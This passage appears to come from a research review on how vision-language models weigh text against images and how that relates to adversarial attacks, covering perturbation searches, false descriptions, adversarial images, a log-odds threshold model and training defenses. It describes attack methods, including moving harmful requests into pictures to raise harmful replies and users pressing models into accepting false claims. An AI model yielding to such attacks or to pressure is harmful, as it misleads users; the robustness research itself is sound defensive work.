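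*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) looked for small disturbances that make a model fail. Four VLMs had to draw a box around each object named in the prompt. The study scored them by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's box and the correct one divided by the total area the two boxes cover. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

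The image disturbances included blur, noise, fog and snow. The text disturbances included broken-up words, lookalike letters, garbled openings and soundalikes such as "ella font" for "elephant". An evolutionary search tried up to 5,050 combinations per image, favoring those that lowered the IoU most while changing the input least. Weissl and colleagues ran the search on the image alone, the prompt alone and both together, using only images on which the model had originally scored at least 0.5.

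The next table covers photographs from ImageNet with a single object. It gives the percentage of cases in which the IoU fell below 0.25 or the model returned no usable box.

| Model | Images used | Picture disturbed | Prompt disturbed | Both disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 6 | 94 | 93 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 96 | 21 | 100 | 84 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32 | 78 | 91 | 97 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 52 | 85 | 92 | 92 |

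Qwen3-VL-4B and Nemotron were much more sensitive to the prompt than to the picture. InternVL3.5-8B and Kimi-VL failed often in all three conditions, with no statistically significant difference between conditions. Most of Kimi-VL's failures were answers in the wrong format, so they are weak evidence about whether it could still find the object. InternVL3.5-8B's language model is derived from the Qwen3 series and tokenizes text the same way as Qwen3-VL, so neither the language model's origin nor the tokenization alone explains Qwen3-VL-4B's sensitivity to the prompt.

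To compare the three conditions, Weissl and colleagues use a score that rewards a large loss of accuracy from a small disturbance:

$$\text{SWTD} = \frac{T_0 - T_M}{T_0 + \epsilon}\left(1 - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} a_m\right)$$

Here $T_0$ and $T_M$ are the IoU before and after the disturbance, $M$ is the set of disturbed sources, and $a_m$ is how much source $m$ changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

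This score favors joint disturbances because it averages the prompt and picture changes. Suppose a prompt change of 0.3 lowers the IoU from 0.8 to 0.2. The score is about 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.53. Adding a picture change of 0.02 that has no effect on the model lowers the average change to 0.16 and raises the score to 0.63, although the attacker has altered more of the input. Better evidence for joint disturbances is that they needed significantly smaller prompt changes than text-only ones in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and scene type.

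A garbled instruction also differs from a false passage. Writing "Ella font" for "elephant" makes it harder to know what to look for, but it gives no false information about where the elephant is. Even a model that completely distrusted text would need the instruction to do the task, so sensitivity to the prompt is not the text preference that conflict benchmarks measure.

Some of the prompts were unclear to people too. Paid assessors attempted a sample of the disturbed tasks and rejected 22% of those made for Qwen3-VL-4B because of the prompt and 12% because of the picture. On the tasks they accepted, they averaged an IoU of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the model, so unclear prompts don't explain all of the model's failures.

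Qwen3-VL-4B's 6% failure rate on disturbed pictures doesn't show that it resists adversarial images either. Fog and blur are much weaker than Zini and colleagues' untargeted attacks, which searched over individual pixels and nearly always fooled the older Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

### False descriptions and irrelevant pictures

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions about objects in photographs. Before the question, they placed either unrelated scientific facts or a false description supporting a wrong option. They also asked science questions that need no picture, with an irrelevant picture attached. The table gives accuracy for six of the models.

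| Model | Photograph alone | With unrelated facts | With false description | Text question, black picture | Text question, irrelevant photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 93.4 | 90.0 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 | 93.4 | 43.5 | 62.5 | 56.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.0 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 83.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 86.3 | 80.9 |
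| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99.6 | 99.1 | 96.4 | 86.7 | 82.3 |

False descriptions did by far the most damage to the two smaller LLaVA models. But the descriptions supported a wrong answer and the irrelevant photographs did not, so this doesn't show that text is more dangerous than images. Unrelated facts are a fairer comparison for irrelevant photographs, and the photographs did more harm to five of the six models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 5 points to an irrelevant photograph and nothing to unrelated facts. However, the text questions were harder, and a model that is less sure of its answer is easier to distract.

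Attaching unrelated screenshots of phone apps did even more harm, lowering Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the same science questions to 69%. Adding scraps of badly scanned text to the questions about photographs lowered its accuracy on them by only 0.1 points.

This study and the previous one both tested Qwen3-VL-4B. False descriptions lowered its score by 3 points, while disturbed prompts made it fail on 94% of single-object photographs. The tasks differed, and Weissl and colleagues searched for the worst disturbance, while Cai and colleagues used fixed kinds of text. Even so, the contrast suggests that a model can depend heavily on its instructions without being easily misled by false text.

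### Training a model to ignore the irrelevant source

Cai and colleagues then trained models to keep the right answer when the irrelevant source changed. The training examples included the disturbances described above, and a consistency term penalized the model whenever its answer probabilities shifted between the original and disturbed versions. They also added adversarial disturbances, which were small changes to the model's internal vectors for the irrelevant source, chosen to maximize the model's error.

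The training worked very well on familiar disturbances. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy with false descriptions rose from 43.5% to 98.7%, but training on the disturbed examples alone brought it to 98.1%. InstructBLIP-7B reached only 38% with those examples alone, and 98% when the consistency term was added without adversarial disturbances. For the version with adversarial disturbances but no consistency term, the paper gives two conflicting figures, 32% and 72%.

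Adversarial disturbances helped more on unfamiliar material. On photographs of food, which were not in the training data, InstructBLIP-7B's score fell from 68% to 56% after training on disturbed examples, but adding adversarial disturbances raised it to 93%. On the app screenshots, which were also new, adding adversarial disturbances raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on science questions from 86% to 92%.

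Cai and colleagues disturbed only the irrelevant source, and this mattered. When they disturbed all the vectors, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on ordinary questions about images fell from 66.8% to 61.5%. This limits the method's usefulness against an adversarial image paired with a true passage, because both sources are then relevant to the question and nobody has told the model which one to ignore. They did not test altered pixels.

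### Preference and vulnerability side by side

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is the most useful model for the comparison because Yan and colleagues measured which source it prefers, and Chen and Ghadiyaram attacked it through all three channels. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only other model that appears in both studies and was tested on all three channels.

| Model | Preference in three-way conflicts | Most effective channel, MMA-Bench | Most effective channel, WorldSense |
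|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Image, in over 50% of examples | Prompt | Prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Image 72%, text 7% | Visible words, by about 1 point | Prompt, by 6 points |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B favors images over text, but text in the prompt misled it most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled most often by the source it favors on MMA-Bench, where almost no attack worked, but not on WorldSense.

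Sound gives a similar result. The models Yan and colleagues tested rarely chose the answer that matched the sound, yet Qwen3-Omni-30B gave the suggested answer on 61% of WorldSense questions when speech stating it was added, up from 14% without the speech. Most of the sounds in the preference test were noises such as animal calls or instruments, which are much less explicit than a voice stating an answer.

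The visible words are also a poor match for image preference, because they add a false message to a picture that still shows the real object. A model that strongly prefers images could trust the words, or it could trust the object and ignore the words.

Chen and Ghadiyaram also ran a test that avoids this mismatch, in which speech suggested one wrong answer and visible words suggested another. This lets us compare the suggestion a model followed more often with the one that worked better alone. They were the same in seven of the eight combinations of model and question type on MMA-Bench. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about sound, where visible words worked better alone but the model followed speech more often when the two conflicted. The seven matches are the best sign so far that preference and vulnerability go together when the materials are the same. However, visible words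 worked better than speech in all eight separate tests, so we can't tell from the matches whether preference explains differences between models. Some of the margins were also well under a point.

The next table shows four VLMs' text preference on MC² and how much accuracy each lost when given false descriptions in Cai and colleagues' test.

| Model | Text preference on MC² | Points lost to false descriptions |
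|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92% | 65 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84% | 3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 75% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40% | 3 |

The model with the strongest text preference was the easiest to mislead, but the other models did not follow this pattern. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text more than twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MC², yet it lost no more accuracy here. Its much lower text preference on Deng and colleagues' photographs would have predicted this result better. Cai and colleagues asked about easily recognized objects, so the photographs may have given the Qwen models enough evidence to reject the text.

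The comparisons of images against text used two models, and those with false descriptions used four, with different questions on each side. None of the image attacks used optimized pixel changes.

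## What preference in ordinary conflicts predicts about attacks

Most researchers have measured preference and attack success in separate experiments, with different questions and different kinds of text. The rule that Barua and colleagues fitted to ordinary conflicts allows a more precise comparison. It adds the passage's evidence, the image's evidence and the model's prior, each with a fitted weight, so we can work out what it predicts when the passage is true and the image has been attacked. They didn't test the rule on adversarial images, so the predictions below are inferences from it.

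### How much false evidence an image needs

Suppose the passage correctly says that the sky is blue, and an attacker has altered the photograph so that it supports "green". The log-odds of "blue" over "green" are then

$$s = \beta_T e_T - \beta_V f + \pi_0$$

Here $f$ is the strength of the false evidence, meaning how far the attacked image alone moves the log-odds towards "green". The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. The model prefers "green" when $s$ is negative, which happens when

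$$f > \frac{\beta_T}{\beta_V}\,e_T + \frac{\pi_0}{\beta_V}$$

With a neutral prior, the last term is zero. The model then follows the false image if the image's evidence exceeds the text's evidence multiplied by the weight ratio.

Without an image, a passage with an evidence strength of 4 makes the model 98.2% confident in "blue", counting only the two answers. The table shows how strong the false image would have to be, using the weight ratios that Barua and colleagues published for everyday photographs (VQAv2).

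| Model | Weight ratio, text to image | False evidence needed | Confidence in "green" from the image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.449 | 5.80 | 99.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.044 | 4.18 | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.995 | 3.98 | 98.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.797 | 3.19 | 96.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.620 | 2.48 | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.576 | 2.30 | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.563 | 2.25 | 90.5% |

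The odds differ much more than the percentages do. To overcome the passage, the attacked image has to make "green" about 330 times as likely as "blue" in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only about 10 times as likely in Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is also an outlier, since the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model weights the two sources almost equally. The 3B version's threshold drops to 5.1 if we fit the ratio to averages instead of individual examples.

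The prior can matter as much as the choice of model. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the priors on these questions had a standard deviation of about 2.5, which is equivalent to 4.2 units of false evidence after dividing by the image weight of 0.59. A prior that leans towards the false answer by one standard deviation lowers the threshold from 5.8 to 1.6, while an equal lean towards the true answer raises it to 10. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-4B gives thresholds from 0.8 to 3.7. An attacker who can choose the wrong answer would do well to pick one with a high prior.

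### Erased evidence, false evidence and a bare question

An untargeted attack may destroy the information in the picture. Then $f$ is close to zero and the passage determines the answer. With text evidence of 4 and a neutral prior, the rule gives "blue" a probability of 97% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 85% in Qwen3.5-4B, so even Qwen3.5-4B, which gives text much less weight, should answer correctly. This fits the results of Cui and colleagues, in which BLIP2 made better use of a true description when the attack had damaged the photograph more.

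"Untargeted" describes the attacker's goal, but the altered image can still support a specific wrong answer, as when LLaVA identified a cockatoo in an attacked image as a human. The rule compares two answers at a time, so the true answer has to beat every alternative. An untargeted attack succeeds if the evidence for any one alternative passes the threshold for that answer.

A targeted attack is more dangerous because it can create strong evidence for one false answer. The passage is fixed once written, while the attacker can keep optimizing the picture within the budget. Published success rates don't show how much more likely than the true answer such attacks usually make the false one. Malik and colleagues made LLaVA with a standard CLIP encoder produce chosen captions almost every time, but no passage contradicted the picture. Under those conditions, an attack can succeed by making the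 false answer only slightly more likely than the true one, which wouldn't be enough to overcome a clear passage.

A preference for text gives practically no protection against an adversarial image when the text is only a question. Most image attacks in the literature are of this kind, including those of Malik and colleagues. The weights describe how a model combines two sources, so they don't apply when it has only one. If the model's prior is neutral, any net evidence for "green" is enough to make it answer "green". The prior can still help, as it probably did when Xu and colleagues failed to make a model answer "partly" to a question about which animal was in the picture. Adding a true passage hardly helps if it doesn't mention the disputed fact. For example, a description of the sky won't protect an answer about the number of boats below it.

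### Whether the weights would hold under attack

Blur and blacked-out pixels weaken evidence for the right answer, whereas an attack can reverse it. The rule can handle reversal alone, because every photograph in the original tests was meant to support a different answer from its passage, and the formula works the same way whichever source is correct. But the predictions may not hold for evidence as strong as an attack can produce. Ordinary photographs gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B evidence of about 3.4 on average, well below the 5.8 in the example. The reported fits (R² of 0.69 to 0.86) also come from examples in which both sources were damaged, which weakens their evidence. The fits were only slightly worse (0.67 to 0.85) when the tests included undamaged sources, but those tests didn't include images optimized to be as convincing as possible.

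An attack on the whole model might also change how the model uses the passage. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that make a model weigh its sources wrongly, for instance by adding features that draw attention to misleading content or suppress attention to harmless content. If an altered picture halved the weight that Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives to text, the false evidence needed in the example would fall from 5.8 to 2.9, or from 99.7% confidence to 94.8%, and most of the difference between this model and Qwen3.5-4B would disappear.

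Barua and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the weights to stay stable under attack. Adding an interaction between the sources barely improved their predictions, so an ordinary image seems to have little effect on how much the passage counts. But an attacker searches for images that break this pattern. The weights are more likely to hold if the attacker optimizes against the image encoder alone, because that search can't adapt to the passage. Researchers could check this by measuring the log-odds with the passage alone, with the attacked image alone and with both, then comparing the last result with the rule's prediction.

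### Why the text preference ratio is a poor guide

Even if the weights hold, the text preference ratio doesn't measure them. Two models could give both sources full weight and get evidence of strength 4 from the same passage, but get evidence of strength 6 and 2, respectively, from ordinary photographs. In ordinary conflicts, the first model would follow the image and the second would follow the text, so their text preference ratios would be near 0 and 1. Yet in either model, a false image would have to supply evidence stronger than 4 to override the passage.

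The comparison looks even worse for the ratio if we ask how far the attacker has to move the image evidence. Before the attack, the photograph supports the true answer with some strength $v$. The attacker has to cancel that support and then build up enough false evidence, so with a neutral prior the total shift must exceed

$$v + \frac{\beta_T}{\beta_V}\,e_T$$

This comes to 10 for the model that follows images and 6 for the one that follows text. A model that follows text because its vision is poor may therefore be easier to attack than one with good vision, while a model that follows text because it gives text extra weight should be harder to attack. The text preference ratio doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

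Zhang, Wang and colleagues found this confusion in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, whose ranking reversed once the researchers accounted for uncertainty. Their balance point should therefore be a better predictor than the raw ratio, though it also varied between datasets.

The four main models in Barua and colleagues' study show how much the choice of measure matters. The next table replaces the fixed value of 4 for text evidence with each model's own average on everyday photographs. These averages come from false passages, but Deng and colleagues' true descriptions closely resemble their false ones, so the true ones probably supply about as much evidence.

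| Model | Average text evidence | False evidence needed | Evidence from an average photograph | Needed, as a multiple of an average photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8.3 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 12.0 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Gemma3-4B now has the highest threshold, although it weights the sources almost equally. A higher threshold doesn't make it the hardest model to attack, because its probabilities are generally more extreme and a given change to the image may move them further. Qwen2.5-VL-3B still requires the strongest false image relative to an average photograph. For Qwen3.5-4B, an attacked image would need to be only about 15% stronger than an ordinary one.

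### Differences between image encoders

The difficulty of an attack depends on both the required shift in evidence and how far a small change to the pixels moves that evidence, which also differs between models. With text evidence of 4, plus the average photograph's support for the true answer, the attacker has to move the evidence by 9.2 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 5.3 in Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen2.5-VL-3B would lose its advantage if the same pixel change moved its evidence 1.8 times as far. Nobody has measured how far the same pixel change moves the evidence in these two models.

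LLaVA withstood attacks far better when Malik and colleagues replaced standard CLIP with an encoder trained on adversarial images. Their measurements of the encoders' outputs help explain why. With standard CLIP, the outputs for an attacked picture and the original had a cosine similarity of 0.53 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). With the new encoder and further training on attacks, the similarity was about 0.95. Malik and colleagues retrained the language model with each encoder and did not measure its preference for text, so that preference may also have changed. But the tests included no text passage, so a different weighting of text and image could hardly explain the gain.

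Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, combined preference and sensitivity in a single formula. They studied classifiers that process two sources separately and add up the results in a final linear layer. In the symbols used here, and with a neutral prior, they proved that no attack on the image can succeed unless

$$\text{size of the change} \ge \frac{1}{\tau}\left(v + \frac{\beta_T}{\beta_V}\,e_T\right)$$

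where $\tau$ is the most that the image evidence can move per unit of change in the image. Doubling this sensitivity halves the guaranteed protection, whatever the weights are. The proof doesn't cover VLMs, whose layers mix the sources.

These experiments come closest to comparing preference with attack success. The classifiers had to recognize what was happening in video clips with sound. The table gives their accuracy in per cent under four training methods.

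| Training | Original clips | Sound removed | Pictures attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.3 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 11.0 |
| Gradient blending, which balances the sources | 70.4 | 43.0 | 65.6 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 26.2 | 63.2 | 36.9 |
| The researchers' own method | 75.8 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 32.7 |

The standard classifier still had 48% accuracy without the pictures, so it relied mainly on sound. Attacking the sound also did far more damage than attacking the pictures, as we would expect if preference predicts vulnerability. But the sound may have been easier to attack for other reasons. Adversarial training more than tripled accuracy under the attack on sound while hardly changing how much the classifier relied on it. Gradient blending greatly reduced the reliance on sound but raised accuracy under attack by less than 5 points. At least in these small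 classifiers, preference was a poor guide to how well a given model would withstand an attack.

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, argue that the encoder matters less than these results suggest. They attacked 200 photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe each one as "A coconut." In 38 cases, the attack on the encoder reached its goal and the model mentioned a coconut. They used the logit lens to track the word's rank among the model's roughly 152,000 tokens. At the point where the visual tokens enter the language model, the attack had raised "coconut" by an average of 5,724 places for those 38 photographs, and by 3,619 places for a sample of 50 where the model did not mention a coconut. By the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than without the attack for the 38, but 1,580 places lower for the 50. They conclude that the language model amplifies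 the false signal in some cases and suppresses it in others.

If this is right, how the language model handles visual evidence affects whether an attack succeeds, and preference might matter more than the encoder experiments suggest. But the evidence is weak. The shift was already over 50% larger in the susceptible group when the visual tokens entered the language model, and it shrank afterwards in both groups, so "amplifies" is a doubtful description. Arokiaraj and colleagues also defined resistance as the attack on the encoder failing to reach its goal, so the encoder's role is hard to rule out. Once the model had produced "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 photographs, with or without the attack. They call this an architectural constant, but an identical rank for every picture may mean that the measurement didn't use the picture at all. They tested one model and one target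 without a passage, and acknowledge that their layer-by-layer results are only correlations.

### The cost of trusting text

Raising the weight on text relative to images makes false images less effective and false text more effective by the same factor. Suppose the photograph is genuine and supplies evidence of 4 for the right answer, while the passage is false. With a neutral prior, the model follows the passage if the passage's evidence exceeds 4 divided by the weight ratio. That threshold is 2.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, or 94% confidence from the passage alone, and 7.1 for Qwen3.5-4B, or 99.9%. The average false passage in the VQAv2 examples supplied 4.8 to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is above its threshold, and 6.1 to Qwen3.5-4B, which is below.

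This is a bad tradeoff if attackers can also edit the text. Creating an adversarial image takes optimization, but anyone can write a false statement, such as that the sky is green. In some of the models that Weissl and colleagues tested, perturbing the prompt also caused far more failures than perturbing the image, though the perturbed prompts were garbled instructions rather than false passages.

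Training can sometimes avoid the trade-off. After Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicts, it followed pictures of false text over its own correct knowledge 83% of the time, down from 93%. The reported gaps imply that the share for false passages in plain text also fell, from about 88% to 83%. The model followed pictures of true text slightly more often, 84% of the time instead of 80%. It had apparently become slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, which can't be achieved just by changing how much weight it gives each source. These pictures contained ordinary false statements, so the training may not help when an attacker has changed the pixels invisibly.

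A model that trusts text also won't necessarily benefit from true text. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) measures the benefit of true text separately from susceptibility to false text. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, adding true text lowered accuracy on unusual images. Under Barua and colleagues' rule, true text can lower accuracy only if reading the text alone moves the model towards a wrong answer. If it doesn't, these results are exceptions to the rule, and a passage might fail to protect a model even if its evidence looks strong enough.

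### The missing comparison across models

No published study seems to correlate preference scores with the success of adversarial images across a group of VLMs. Lee and colleagues come closest, because they measured preference and tested an attack on three models. Moving a harmful request from text into a picture raised the rate of harmful replies by 3.7 points in Qwen, 7.9 in InternVL and 9.3 in LLaVA. LLaVA had the strongest preference for text, so a simple prediction from preference would have given it the smallest increase. Lee and colleagues didn't calculate a correlation, and three models are too few for one. The attack also tests whether a model refuses a request, which may have little to do with whether it relies on a false picture.

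In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the kind of comparison needed here, but on a different question. For 12 open VLMs, they measured how well the image encoder's features predicted activity in the visual cortex of eight people. They then sent each model 6,400 prompts in which a user pressed it to accept a false claim about an image. Models whose features better matched the early visual cortex accepted such claims less often, with a correlation of −0.44.

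Such a relationship is also hard to establish with only a dozen models. The paper's 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.74 to −0.03, which excludes zero, but a standard significance test would give a p-value of about 0.15. The researchers also calculated a separate correlation for each combination of six brain regions and five kinds of pressure. Only one of those 30 correlations was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. With 12 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 to reach that level, and the effective number of models is smaller because some come from the same family.

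A study of preference and adversarial images would face the same difficulty, so it would need more models or a very strong effect. It would also have to measure each model's weighting of text and image separately from its evidence strength, and run the same attacks with and without a true passage. Without the passage, the rule gives no reason to expect this weighting to predict attack success.
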